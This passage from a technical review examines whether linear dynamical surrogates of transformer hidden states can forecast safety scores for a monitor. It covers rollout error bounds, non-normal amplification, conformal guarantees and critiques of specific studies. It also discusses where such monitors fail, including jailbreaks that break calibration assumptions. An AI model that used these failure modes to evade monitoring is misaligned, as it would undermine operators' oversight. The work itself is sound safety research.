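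The derivation assumes nothing about the transformer. It holds without linear dynamics, a complete state or the same weights at every step, because $e$ includes the errors that result from lacking them. The bound is therefore very general, but it is only as reliable as our knowledge of $e$.

Existing surrogates are far too inaccurate for a bound of this kind to be useful. Kayal and Dashti's average one-step error across layers was 0.190 times the length of the true vector. Under the generous assumptions that 0.190 is the worst case, hidden states keep a constant length and $L$ is 1, the bound reaches 0.95 lengths after five steps and 6.84 after 36. A forecast of all zeros has an error of exactly 1, so from the sixth step on the bound doesn't guarantee that the surrogate does any better. The real rollout error could be much smaller, since errors from different steps can cancel, but the bound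 doesn't account for cancellation.

### Average error and worst-case error

Researchers usually report the average one-step error on test data, but the bound depends on the largest. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 steps could mean that every step has an error near 0.01, or that 999 steps have an error of 0.005 and one has an error of 5. If the model goes from refusing a request to answering it at that one step, the surrogate fails to predict the change the operator needed to know about.

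The largest error in the test set is a better estimate of $e$, but it is still optimistic. If none of 300 independent test conversations exceeds a given error, up to 1% of future conversations could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. The 36 layer steps of a single prompt don't count as 36 independent tests.

An average error supports a weaker claim. Averaging the derivation over conversations gives the same formula with average errors in place of $e$, if later conversations come from the same distribution as the test ones. With an average error of 0.01 at every step and $L = 1$, the average error after 36 steps is at most 0.36. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of conversations can then have an error of 3.6 or more.

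*An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) derives a similar recursion for EDMD. Errors are root mean squares over states, and the norm of the Koopman operator replaces $L$. The error added at each step can be calculated using one extra matrix, computed from the same recordings. If the dynamics preserve the distribution of states, the operator's norm is 1, so the errors from separate steps add up without being amplified. This gives a multi-step guarantee, but it holds in the limit of unlimited data and bounds the average error over states, not the error in any particular conversation.

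Results from surrogates for physical equations also suggest caution about average error. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, trained 750 neural networks, 50 for each combination of three architectures and five families of equations. The Fourier Neural Operator had the lowest error of the three architectures on ordinary test data in all five families, but on Poisson's equation it was the least robust to perturbed inputs and changes of resolution. On the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, all three architectures deteriorated substantially in long rollouts, regardless of their ordinary test error.

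### Stable surrogates that amplify errors

A common way to check a linear surrogate is to look at its eigenvalues. If they all have magnitude below 1, every error eventually dies out, and engineers call the matrix stable. But $L$ is not an eigenvalue and can be much larger than any of them. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8. An error of 0.01 in the second coordinate produces an error of 0.05 in the first after one step. The error in the first coordinate peaks at 0.135 after six steps, and takes 38 steps to fall below 0.01. Over a 36-step forecast, this stable surrogate does nothing but make the original error worse.

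A surrogate also adds new errors at each step. If this one makes an error of 0.01 in the second coordinate at every step, always with the same sign, the total error after 36 steps is 2.39. Using the largest eigenvalue, 0.9, in place of $L$ in the formula would wrongly give a bound of 0.10. The correct value of $L$ is 5.14, which gives a bound of around $10^{23}$, valid but too large to be useful.

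For a linear surrogate there is a much better bound. An error made $k$ steps before the end reaches the end multiplied by $A^k$, so

$$E_n \le e \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \|A^k\|.$$

In the example, this gives a bound of 2.40, almost exactly the largest error that can occur. The bound is quick to compute for a surrogate with 32 or 100 coordinates, so there is little reason to report the cruder one.

The amplification comes from eigenvectors that are far from perpendicular. A normal matrix, one that commutes with its transpose, has perpendicular eigenvectors, so its $L$ equals the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, argue that non-normal dynamics are an important cause of drift in neural networks that simulate physical systems. They linearise the network around its own forecast and add two training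 penalties, one on non-normal matrices and one on successive matrices that don't commute. In a test on a wave equation, they trained on 200-step trajectories and ran rollouts up to 25 times as long. The penalties made forecasts slightly worse at very short range and better at long range.

Their theory is less convincing than their experiment. They write that errors can grow for a while even when each step is a contraction. This is false if a contraction means a spectral norm below 1, because every step then shrinks every error. Their theorem assumes a spectral norm below 1 at each step, so it improves the estimate of how fast errors decay but doesn't cover the growth that motivates the paper.

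Eigenvalues are even less informative for a surrogate that switches between matrices. Take

$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, and applying either matrix twice in a row reduces any error to zero. Alternating between them quadruples an error in the second coordinate every two steps. The error of a switching surrogate can therefore grow without limit even though each regime looks very stable on its own, so an error bound has to cover the sequences of regimes that might occur.

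Small errors in estimating a non-normal matrix can also shift its eigenvalues substantially. Changing the zero in the lower left of $A$ to 0.004 raises an eigenvalue to 1, and any larger value makes the surrogate unstable. Colbrook and colleagues recommend computing the pseudospectrum, the set of values that the eigenvalues could reach if the operator changed by up to a given small amount. It shows both this sensitivity and the risk of temporary growth, which the eigenvalues alone do not show.

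### When a bound settles the safety score

Suppose the safety readout is linear. It computes the score $w \cdot z$ and classifies a state as unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold $c$. The true and predicted scores differ by at most $\|w\|E_n$. If $B_n$ is the bound on $E_n$, the predicted class is certain only if

$$\|w\|\,B_n < |\,w\cdot\hat z_n - c\,|.$$

The right-hand side is the margin, the predicted distance to the threshold in units of the score. This table uses $e = 0.01$, $\|w\| = 1$ and a constant predicted margin of 0.5.

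| $L$ | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 36 steps | Last step with a certain class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 49 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 2.99 | 18 |

When the condition fails, the prediction may still be right, but the bound no longer rules out the other class. An operator who wants no missed cases would have to raise the alarm whenever the predicted score is above the threshold or no more than $\|w\|B_n$ below it. If true scores range from −1 to 1 and the threshold is 0, a bound of 2.99 keeps the alarm on all the time.

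An error at right angles to the safety direction doesn't affect a one-step forecast of the safety score, but it may turn towards that direction later in a rollout. Under the matrix $A$, errors in the second coordinate spread to the first. For a linear surrogate, replacing $\|A^k\|$ in the sum with the length of the row vector $w^{\top}A^k$ gives a bound on the error in the score. With $e = 0.01$ and 36 steps, that bound is 2.4 for a score that measures the first coordinate and 0.05 for one that measures the second. The surrogate and its one-step error are the same in both cases, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge whether a surrogate's safety forecasts are reliable.

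Explained variance is a particularly poor guide to how well a surrogate predicts safety. Suppose topic, syntax and other ordinary features of a hidden state have a total variance of 999, and one further coordinate is $+1$ when the model is about to comply with a harmful request and $-1$ when it is about to refuse. If both outcomes are equally common, this coordinate has a variance of 1. A surrogate that predicts everything else perfectly but always sets the safety coordinate to zero explains 99.9% of the variance. Its relative error is about 3%, a sixth of what Kayal and Dashti measured, yet it predicts refusal no better than chance. A surrogate that tracked only the safety coordinate would explain 0.1% of the variance and classify every case correctly.

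DMD's usual truncation produces the first of these surrogates. The margin condition correctly gives no guarantee for it, because the surrogate is off by 1 at every step and its predicted margin is zero. Adding the safety coordinate to the reduced state by hand makes its current value available, but its next value may depend on other small coordinates that the truncation discarded. The only direct check is to measure the error of the forecast score.

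### What enlarges the one-step error

Four things increase $e$: the information lost in projecting the hidden state onto a short vector, a set of functions that isn't closed under the dynamics, a finite number of recordings, and noise in those recordings.

Measurement noise makes the fitted dynamics decay too fast, as *Dynamic mode decomposition of noisy flow data* (2024) explains. Suppose a single coordinate grows by 2% per step and is recorded with noise whose variance is 5% of the signal's. Least squares divides the true factor of 1.02 by 1.05, which gives 0.971. Over 36 steps the real coordinate doubles, but the surrogate predicts that it will shrink to about a third. Software can record hidden states almost exactly, so this bias matters less for transformers than for wind tunnel measurements. Randomness from sampled tokens differs from measurement noise because it changes the next state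 without corrupting the record of the current one.

The main convergence theorem for EDMD, from Korda and Mezić's *On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator* (2017), covers error from both limited data and a limited dictionary of functions. With the dictionary fixed, the EDMD matrix converges to the best approximation the dictionary allows as the number of samples goes to infinity. As the dictionary then grows towards a complete set of functions, forecasts over any fixed number of steps converge to the true values. The theorem also covers the loss from coordinates that the projection discards, since discarding a coordinate amounts to leaving a function out of the dictionary.

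The theorem requires samples drawn independently from one distribution, or a single infinitely long trajectory that visits every part of the state space in the right proportions. The Koopman operator must also be bounded, meaning it can't enlarge functions without limit. Even then, the forecasts converge only in mean square, so large errors can persist on a shrinking set of states. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so a modeller can't use it to determine how many functions are enough.

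No finite dictionary of functions is enough for every safety score at once. Colbrook and colleagues explain that, apart from special cases, the Koopman operator is not compact, so no sequence of finite matrices approximates it uniformly. The forecasts for any one score become accurate as the dictionary grows, but a dictionary of any size still predicts some other score of the same overall size badly.

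Nüske, Peitz and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control*, work out how much data the first limit needs. For $N$ functions, the sufficient number of samples is

$$m \ge \frac{N^2}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}\,\|\Sigma\|_F^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a rescaled version of the target error in the matrix, $\delta$ is a third of the permitted probability of failure, and $\Sigma$ collects the standard deviations of the quantities that the fit averages. This is the version for independent samples. With 100 functions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the fraction alone is 60 million. Kayal and Dashti fitted 100 directions to 3,600 pairs for each subject.

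That comparison is somewhat unfair, since Nüske and colleagues call their own bound coarse, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice. In one of Korda and Mezić's examples, which used polynomials up to degree eight, forecasts from 100 samples were about as accurate as forecasts from unlimited data, though estimating the eigenvalues accurately took many more samples. The more serious limitation is that the bound only compares the estimated matrix with the best matrix for the chosen dictionary of functions, and doesn't measure how good that dictionary is. If the dictionary lacks the safety direction, the surrogate will converge to the wrong answer as more data is added.

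The residual of the least-squares fit can be small even when the dictionary is bad. Haseli and Cortés (2022), in *Temporal Forward-Backward Consistency, Not Residual Error, Measures the Prediction Accuracy*, point out that the residual depends on which basis the modeller chooses for the same space of functions. For example, dividing a badly predicted function by 1,000 almost removes its contribution to the total error, though the surrogate can still represent exactly the same functions. They propose fitting the dynamics both forwards and backwards in time and measuring how far the two fits are from being inverses. The resulting index gives a tight upper bound on the relative root-mean-square error of every function the dictionary can express, so it covers the worst possible readout among them, but the error is still averaged over states.

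### Weeding out spurious eigenvalues

Adding functions to EDMD doesn't necessarily remove spurious eigenvalues. Colbrook and colleagues demonstrate the problem on an undamped oscillator, using 50 functions and 20,000 pairs of states. The true spectrum is the unit circle, but most of the computed eigenvalues lie elsewhere.

Colbrook and Townsend (2021), in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, introduced residual DMD to deal with this. For each computed eigenvalue $\lambda$ and its function $g$, it calculates how badly $g$ fails to be multiplied by $\lambda$ from each recorded state $x_m$ to its successor $y_m$. With equally weighted samples, this is

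$$\mathrm{res}(\lambda, g) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_m |g(y_m) - \lambda g(x_m)|^2}{\sum_m |g(x_m)|^2}}.$$

The algorithm discards every pair whose residual exceeds a chosen $\varepsilon$. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) describes this as a clean-up step after ordinary EDMD, and the step needs no extra recordings.

The one-trajectory fit in the earlier worked example gave a spurious eigenvalue of 0.41, with the function $x_2 - 0.61x_1$. On starting points spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, its residual is 0.33, while the residual of the genuine eigenvalue 0.9 is zero. On the two steps used for the fit, both residuals are zero, so telling the eigenvalues apart requires computing the residuals on new trajectories.

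Colbrook and Townsend prove that, for a system that follows one fixed rule, every computed eigenvalue with a residual of at most $\varepsilon$ lies in the $\varepsilon$-pseudospectrum in the limit of unlimited data. For normal operators, this means each such eigenvalue is within $\varepsilon$ of the true spectrum, but for non-normal operators it may be much further away. With $m$ independent random samples, the error in the estimates used to compute the residual typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times the data.

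Checking residuals can also leave parts of the spectrum undetected. For a simple shift operator whose spectrum is the whole unit circle, EDMD with a natural choice of functions returns only the eigenvalue 0. Residual DMD correctly rejects that value, leaving no estimate of the spectrum. Colbrook and Townsend offer a second algorithm that searches a grid of candidate values instead of taking candidates from EDMD.

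A small residual also limits forecasting error. Suppose a safety score is close to an eigenfunction of the Koopman operator, with a residual of 0.01 and $|\lambda| \le 1$, and the operator has norm 1. Then multiplying the score by $\lambda$ at each step gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.36 after 36 steps, relative to the score's overall size. This would be a useful guarantee if someone found such a score in a language model and the assumptions held.

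### Assumptions that transformers break

The assumption that one fixed rule governs the dynamics fails across layers, and also across tokens when the state is incomplete. The theorems also assume independent samples or one infinitely long trajectory, but replies are finite, consecutive states are correlated, and users don't choose prompts at random. Token sampling makes the next state random, and attackers make the data unrepresentative.

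An incomplete state puts a floor under $e$ that no amount of data removes. Suppose two recorded states are a distance $\eta$ apart and their successors are a distance $d$ apart. The surrogate's two predictions can be at most $L\eta$ apart, so at least one of them must have an error of

$$e \ge \frac{d - L\eta}{2}.$$

If $\eta = 0.01$, $d = 1$ and $L = 1.1$, then $e$ is at least 0.49. Reducing $e$ to 0.01 would require $L = 98$, which would make the rollout bound too large to be useful. Pairs like this can arise when the reduced state leaves out relevant context, or when two complete states lie on opposite sides of a boundary between refusing and complying. Researchers can search their recordings for such pairs before fitting a surrogate, and a few bad pairs would show that no surrogate of that state can have a useful worst-case bound.

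### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction drops the worst case and asks only for a limit that holds with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use in robots and other autonomous systems. The method needs a set of calibration conversations that played no part in the fitting. For each one, run the surrogate and record a single number $R_i$, such as the largest difference between the forecast and true safety scores over the next ten steps. Sort the $m$ numbers from smallest to largest and let $q$ be the one in position

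$$p = \lceil (m+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

The forecast for a new conversation will then have an error of at most $q$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 99 calibration conversations and $\delta = 0.05$, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration conversations, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new conversation is statistically no different from the calibration ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The proof does not use $L$, linearity or a complete state, and it allows for sampled tokens because each $R_i$ comes from a continuation that the model actually generated. In the margin condition, $q$ replaces $\|w\|B_n$.

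The error bound is guaranteed only if the new conversation resembles those used for calibration. Lindemann and colleagues require the calibration and new errors to be independent draws from the same distribution or, more generally, exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. An attacker deliberately breaks this condition by inventing a new jailbreak.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over all conversations. If 1% of them are jailbreaks, a 95% guarantee can hold even if the forecast fails on every jailbreak. Calibrating on jailbreaks alone gives a guarantee for attacks that resemble the collected ones, but it requires many examples.

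The guarantee is equally valid for a bad surrogate, but the error bound $q$ will be large. Comparing $q$ across forecasters calibrated on the same conversations therefore shows which one has the tighter guarantee. If the identity baseline, which predicts that the hidden state doesn't change, has a $q$ no larger than the surrogate's, then modeling the dynamics has not tightened the guarantee.

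## Fits to hidden states across layers

Layers are the easiest time step to study because a single pass through a model gives a complete trajectory with no random sampling. Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues found in *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear* (2024) that a linear map takes the hidden states of one layer almost perfectly to those of the next, with a similarity score of about 0.99. The match was best in the middle layers. Kayal and Dashti cite this finding to support their own work, but their task is harder because their surrogate uses the same matrix for every layer.

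### One matrix for 36 layers

The experiments used seven base models, which have had no training in following instructions or refusing requests. Four were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and three were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The prompts were 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each subject had its own DMD matrix of rank 100.

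On Qwen2.5-3B the mean one-step error over all 57 subjects was 0.184, ranging from 0.121 for the best subject to 0.207 for the worst. (The figure of 0.190 quoted earlier covers the five subjects for which they also computed the identity baseline.) The error varies much more with depth:

| Transition | Variance explained | Implied relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 | 1.02 |
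| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Layers 3 to 33, each step | about 0.99 | about 0.10 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

At the first step, the surrogate does slightly worse than predicting all zeros. The first three steps and the last one account for nearly half the total error over 36 layers. The other six models look similar, with a median variance explained between 0.987 and 0.998.

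Kayal and Dashti conclude that the transformer is nearly linear in the interior and strongly nonlinear at both ends, but the claim about the ends doesn't follow from their fit. A matrix that fits 30 similar steps well can fit a different step badly even if that step is linear. Least squares also gives little weight to the early hidden states if they are much shorter than the later ones. Fitting a separate matrix to the first step would show whether that step is nonlinear.

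### Nearly linear or nearly unchanged

The 0.99 for the interior is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation doesn't subtract the average hidden state first. Suppose every hidden state at some layer is the sum of a vector of length 10 that all prompts share and a vector of length 1, at right angles to it, that differs between prompts. A surrogate that always predicts the shared vector has a relative error of just under 0.10 and scores 0.99, but it misses everything that differs between prompts, including whatever separates a refusal from an answer. The published figures don't show how much of the 0.99 comes from a shared vector like this.

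Kayal and Dashti report the identity baseline only as an average over layers, so the surrogate's 22% advantage could come mostly from the interior layers or mostly from a few steps near the ends. A layer-by-layer baseline would help distinguish these cases.

In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) fit a separate matrix to each layer. They divide its error by the size of the layer's update, which is the error of the identity baseline (predicting no change). Before fitting, they whiten the states by subtracting the average and rescaling all directions to equal variance, so a large shared vector can't improve the result.

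On Llama 2 7B, with a fixed set of short prompts, this ratio averaged 0.45 in the first third of the layers, 0.58 in the middle third and 0.72 in the last third. Even a linear rule fitted to a single layer therefore removes only about 28% of the baseline's error in the last third.

Kim and colleagues also found that the ratio rises with model size, which seems to conflict with other results. Kayal and Dashti found about the same variance explained at every size, and Nettasinghe and Joseph, who test local linear surrogates by injecting perturbations, found better agreement in larger models. Kim and colleagues' finding is compatible with Kayal and Dashti's if larger models make smaller updates relative to the hidden state, because the next state is then easy to predict even though a linear rule can miss most of the update. Kim and colleagues warn that a tiny update can make the ratio large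 even when the absolute error is small, and they use the ratio mainly to flag unreliable fits.

Kayal and Dashti mention no held-out prompts, so their reported errors are probably training errors, although a rank-100 fit to 3,600 pairs has limited room to overfit. They also start every prediction from a true state, whereas a rollout feeds each prediction into the next step. A rollout confined to the interior layers would probably do better than one over the full depth. Under the same generous assumptions as before, with an error of 0.10 per step, the worst-case error bound reaches the length of the true vector after ten layers instead of five.

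### A fingerprint of the topic

Kayal and Dashti use DMD to recognise topics. For each subject, they take the subspace spanned by the 50 strongest DMD modes as a "fingerprint" and compare subjects by the angles between these subspaces. The study does not predict any safety outcome, and base models have little refusal behaviour to predict.

On Qwen2.5-3B, 72% of subjects had a nearest neighbour from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% expected by chance. When each subject's questions were split in half and a fingerprint was fitted to each half, the nearest match for one half was the other half of the same subject 97% of the time. Econometrics and computer security were both unexpectedly close to machine learning, perhaps because the model processes quantitative subjects in similar ways.

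A safety monitor could hardly use these fingerprints in their current form, because each one needs at least dozens of prompts on a known topic, and a monitor has to score a single conversation. The fingerprints may also have little to do with dynamics. Using all 100 modes gave the same 72%, and the span of all 100 modes is the range of the fitted matrix, which doesn't depend on how the eigenvalues rank the modes. That range might closely resemble the subspace the hidden states occupy anyway. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare the fingerprints with static summaries, such as a topic's mean hidden state, and that these might work equally well.

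### A separate rule for each layer

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured what it costs to make all layers share one rule. They ran Wikipedia text through three models and fitted surrogates whose dictionary combined the main directions of the hidden state with random cosine functions. These are the relative errors on held-out steps:

| Model | One rule for all layers | A rule for each layer |
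|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.433 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 |

The gap is smaller in the larger models, but on Qwen3-8B the shared rule still has about a fifth more error. These errors are measured on the dictionary functions, so they aren't comparable with Kayal and Dashti's. The eigenvalues also differed roughly 3 to 12 times as much between neighbouring layers as between two fits to separate halves of one layer's data.

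Even the better column overstates how well the surrogate would forecast, because Dhor and Chen give it each layer's real attention output as an input. A surrogate running ahead of the model would have to predict that output. When they regressed the attention output on their functions of the token's own hidden state, the regression explained only 8% of the variance on GPT-2-small, 22% on Gemma and 16% on Qwen3-8B. Much of the rest presumably comes from other tokens. These figures roughly measure the problem of incomplete states, since a small surrogate given only one token's hidden state can't predict most of what attention will add to it.

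The fitted matrices are also far from normal. A normal matrix has an eigenvector condition number of 1, but the fitted matrices had condition numbers of 79 on GPT-2-small, 38 on Gemma and 495 on Qwen3-8B. With such matrices, a rollout can amplify errors much more than the eigenvalues suggest.

Dhor and Chen also tested which directions to keep when forecasting several layers ahead. They used 8 to 64 directions of GPT-2-small's current hidden state to predict later ones directly, without a rollout. They scored each choice of directions on a scale where 0 is the best possible choice and 1 is a random one. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, beat the surrogate's own modes by 0.48 at one layer ahead and by 0.12 at nine, and the modes did not do better at any distance. Keeping high-variance directions, as DMD does, is therefore reasonable when the goal is low overall prediction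 error.

### The failure of the Gaussian kernel

Kayal and Dashti also tried kernel DMD, and they take its failure as evidence that a linear surrogate is sufficient. They used a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which treats two hidden states as similar only if the distance between them is small compared with the bandwidth $\sigma$. They tried five bandwidths, from 0.1 to 2 times a standard choice based on the median distance between states, each with and without whitening. The best error was 0.64, against 0.190 for plain DMD.

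The details suggest a poorly configured kernel. Six of the ten settings had errors above 1, with the worst at 11.83, so predicting all zeros would have been more accurate. Without whitening, the error fell each time the bandwidth shrank, and the best result came from the smallest bandwidth tested. Kayal and Dashti therefore stopped before reaching a minimum, but I doubt that smaller bandwidths would produce a useful surrogate. If the standard choice is the median distance between states, two states that far apart already have a similarity of $e^{-50}$ at the smallest bandwidth. Each recorded state would then affect predictions only for states very close to it, and the surrogate would mostly be memorising.

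One bandwidth also has to suit every layer. Dhor and Chen found that hidden states grew 4.4 times longer across the layers they analysed in Qwen3-8B, so a distance that is small near the output may be large near the input. Their cosine functions approximate a Gaussian kernel, with a bandwidth chosen for hidden states of up to 2,304 numbers. They deliberately kept this bandwidth for Qwen3-8B, whose states have 4,096. Fits to separate halves of the data disagreed most at layer 26 of that model, where their eigenvalues differed by 0.145, compared with 0.056 or less in every other layer they checked across the three models.

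Adding functions to the plain coordinates can't increase the training error of an ordinary least-squares fit, because the fit can give the new functions zero weight. Kayal and Dashti instead replaced the coordinates with a kernel and added a regularisation term to keep the calculation stable. The error rose from 0.190 to 0.64 because of those choices, so the increase doesn't show that transformer layers lack nonlinear structure worth modelling. A fairer experiment would keep the coordinates, add some nonlinear functions and measure the error on new prompts.

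Another option is to learn the functions, as a Koopman autoencoder does. Aswani and Jabari trained theirs on classifiers for two small tasks, recognising handwritten digits and sorting the points of a yin-yang pattern, adding a training term to preserve the topology of the data. As data pass through a classifier's layers, tangled classes gradually separate into simpler shapes, and the surrogate reproduced this progression. The result is encouraging for learned functions, but these classifiers are much smaller than language models, and reproducing the overall shape of the data is a less demanding test than predicting individual hidden states.

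### Surrogates that replace layers

A low relative error doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network can use the prediction. A more demanding test is to replace some layers with the surrogate and check the final output. Aswani and colleagues did this with a single layer of their small digit classifier.

Several groups have run this test on larger models, usually to reduce the compute they need. *TOAST* (Cannistraci, 2026) studies vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. It replaces whole groups of layers with linear maps, without further training, and performance held up or improved on some tasks. In some cases the replacement was the identity, which amounts to deleting the layers. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces layers of language models with a linear map estimated from a small calibration set. It removes up to a quarter of the layers while keeping more than 90% of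 the original performance.

*Dynamic Mode Decomposition Along Depth in Vision Transformers* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) applies DMD to hidden states across layers. According to Kayal and Dashti, it tests whether a low-rank linear operator can replace several successive layers, with the goal of compression.

These results support the idea that many of a transformer's layers compute something simple, but they're limited evidence for surrogates. Where the identity works as a replacement, the layers were contributing little to the task, so predicting their outputs well is not much of an achievement for a surrogate. Results from a map that jumps across a group of layers in one step also don't show how well a surrogate works when it has to use its own predictions as input.

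Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, ran a full rollout, in which the surrogate starts from the encoded image and then receives only its own output. They used the base-size version of DINOv2, a vision transformer with 12 layers, and divided its layers into a few groups of consecutive layers with similar hidden states. For each group they trained one block with the same design as an ordinary transformer layer and applied it once for every layer in the group.

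A three-block surrogate trained on one-step errors alone classified 3.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Adding a loss on the rollout raised accuracy to 72.7%. Further changes, chiefly training the three blocks together, raised it to 83.0%, close to the original model's 84.5%.

So a surrogate trained only for one-step prediction can be nearly useless after 12 steps, even when the same architecture can produce a good rollout. Plain DMD is also a one-step fit. A linear rule's errors might compound less than those of these blocks, but testing that would require a rollout on a real language model, which Kayal and Dashti didn't run.

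The final surrogate's success doesn't transfer easily to safety forecasting. It tracks every token, so its state is complete, but each step takes as much computation as a real layer, so it can't reach later layers before the model does. Its fidelity also depended on the readout, so a safety score would need to be tested separately. On image segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, the surrogate scored 43.0 against the original's 47.5, a loss of 9.5%, compared with 1.8% for classification.

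In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that their surrogates reconstructed untrained vision transformers better than trained ones. A good fit can therefore come largely from the architecture, in which each layer adds to the previous layer's state, rather than from training.

The same caution applies to their use of DMD. They averaged DINOv2's hidden states over tokens of each type, scaled them to length 1 and fitted a matrix of rank 10. Its eigenvalues clustered just inside the unit circle, near 1. They interpret this as weak contraction towards a stable direction, but small updates alone would produce much of this pattern, because the eigenvalues of the identity are all 1.

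Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, doubt that similar layers repeat one rule, because different layers that each make a small update would also produce similar neighbouring hidden states. They train a single new layer to predict the hidden state at the end of each group of similar layers from the one at its start. On natural images, the resulting model remains competitive with the original at half the depth.

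Tomar and colleagues keep attention in the replacement layer because a fixed linear map can't adapt how tokens exchange information to the input. They argue that this is why linear replacements lose more accuracy. Keeping attention is a problem for anyone who wants a fast surrogate, because a small linear rule gets its attractive savings by leaving attention out. Halving the depth saves about half the computation.

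### Forecasting failed training runs

Kim and colleagues use their layer-by-layer fits to forecast failed training runs, not unsafe output. Training a transformer sometimes diverges, meaning the loss or its gradients grow uncontrollably and the computation is wasted. They count a run as diverged if its loss ever exceeds 50 or its gradient norm exceeds 500.

Before training starts, one paper passes a set of inputs through the untrained network once and fits a whitened DMD matrix to each layer. The risk score is the share of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05. A high share means that the layers barely damp signals. The paper argues that disturbances then persist and make training less stable, especially at high learning rates.

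The score's AUROC was 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging run scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best gradient or loss baseline, which counts loss spikes over the first 500 training steps, reached 0.758.

This result is far less impressive given the design of the experiment, which comprised 214 runs on a memory task. Five groups of networks each normalised hidden states in a different way, and a sixth used no normalisation. Of the 84 runs without normalisation, 81 diverged, while none of the other 130 did. A rule that flags every network without normalisation would therefore have an AUROC of 0.989, which is inside the confidence interval for the spectral score (0.986 to 1.000).

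The eigenvalues also don't work as a conventional stability check here. In networks with DeepNorm, one of the five normalisation methods, nearly all eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1.05, yet no run diverged.

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening on the eigenvalues. At high learning rates, 16 of 24 networks without normalisation diverged. With a training penalty that discourages eigenvalues well above 1 and steers the share of eigenvalues near 1 towards a moderate target, 3 of 24 diverged. With three generic penalties that used about the same amount of compute, 11 to 13 diverged.

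The penalty also helped language models with normalisation. On real text, across three model sizes, 11 of 72 runs diverged without the penalty and 3 of 72 with it. If the score identified those 11 runs before training began, that would be much stronger evidence that it can forecast divergence than distinguishing networks with normalisation from those without.

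## Fits to hidden states across sentences of reasoning

A surrogate that steps through sentences could in principle alert an operator several sentences before a model writes something harmful, whereas one that steps through layers predicts less than one token ahead. Carson and Reisizadeh built the most complete sentence-level surrogate and also tried to predict a failure with it.

### Four regimes in forty dimensions

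They collected written reasoning from eight open models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, on standard question-answering and maths benchmarks, and recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence. This gave about 9,800 trajectories with about 40,000 steps in total, or only about four steps each.

A single linear rule fitted to all the steps had an $R^2$ of 0.51. $R^2$ is the share of variance explained, and by the usual convention always predicting the average state scores 0. The errors of this fit fell into clusters, which Carson and Reisizadeh took as a sign of hidden regimes. Standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity favoured four regimes, so the surrogate is

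$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_{Z_t}V^{\top}h_t + b_{Z_t}\right) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The 40 columns of $V$ are the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, and $Z_t$ is the current regime, which switches at random with fixed probabilities. The surrogate reduces the hidden state to 40 numbers, multiplies them by the regime's own $40 \times 40$ matrix $M$, adds an offset $b$, and converts the result into a change to the full hidden state. It predicts no change in any direction outside the 40. The spread of the noise $\varepsilon_t$ also differs between regimes.

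Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, putting together an answer, or getting stuck in a failure loop. They report no measurements linking this surrogate's regimes to wrong or harmful answers.

The clusters could also come from how the data were filtered or pooled. The fit excluded every step with a length of 10 or less in normalised units. Cutting the middle out of a bell curve leaves two peaks, so a filter like this can create clusters by itself. Pooling eight models can do the same if each model's hidden states move differently. The filter is also a problem for monitoring, because a step's length can't be measured until the model has finished the next sentence.

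### The leakage assumption

The 40 directions hold only about half the variance. To justify discarding the rest, Carson and Reisizadeh define a quantity called projection leakage:

$$L_k = \sup_{x,\ \|v\|\le\epsilon,\ V^{\top}v=0} \frac{\|\mu(x+v)-\mu(x)\|}{\|\mu(x)\|}.$$

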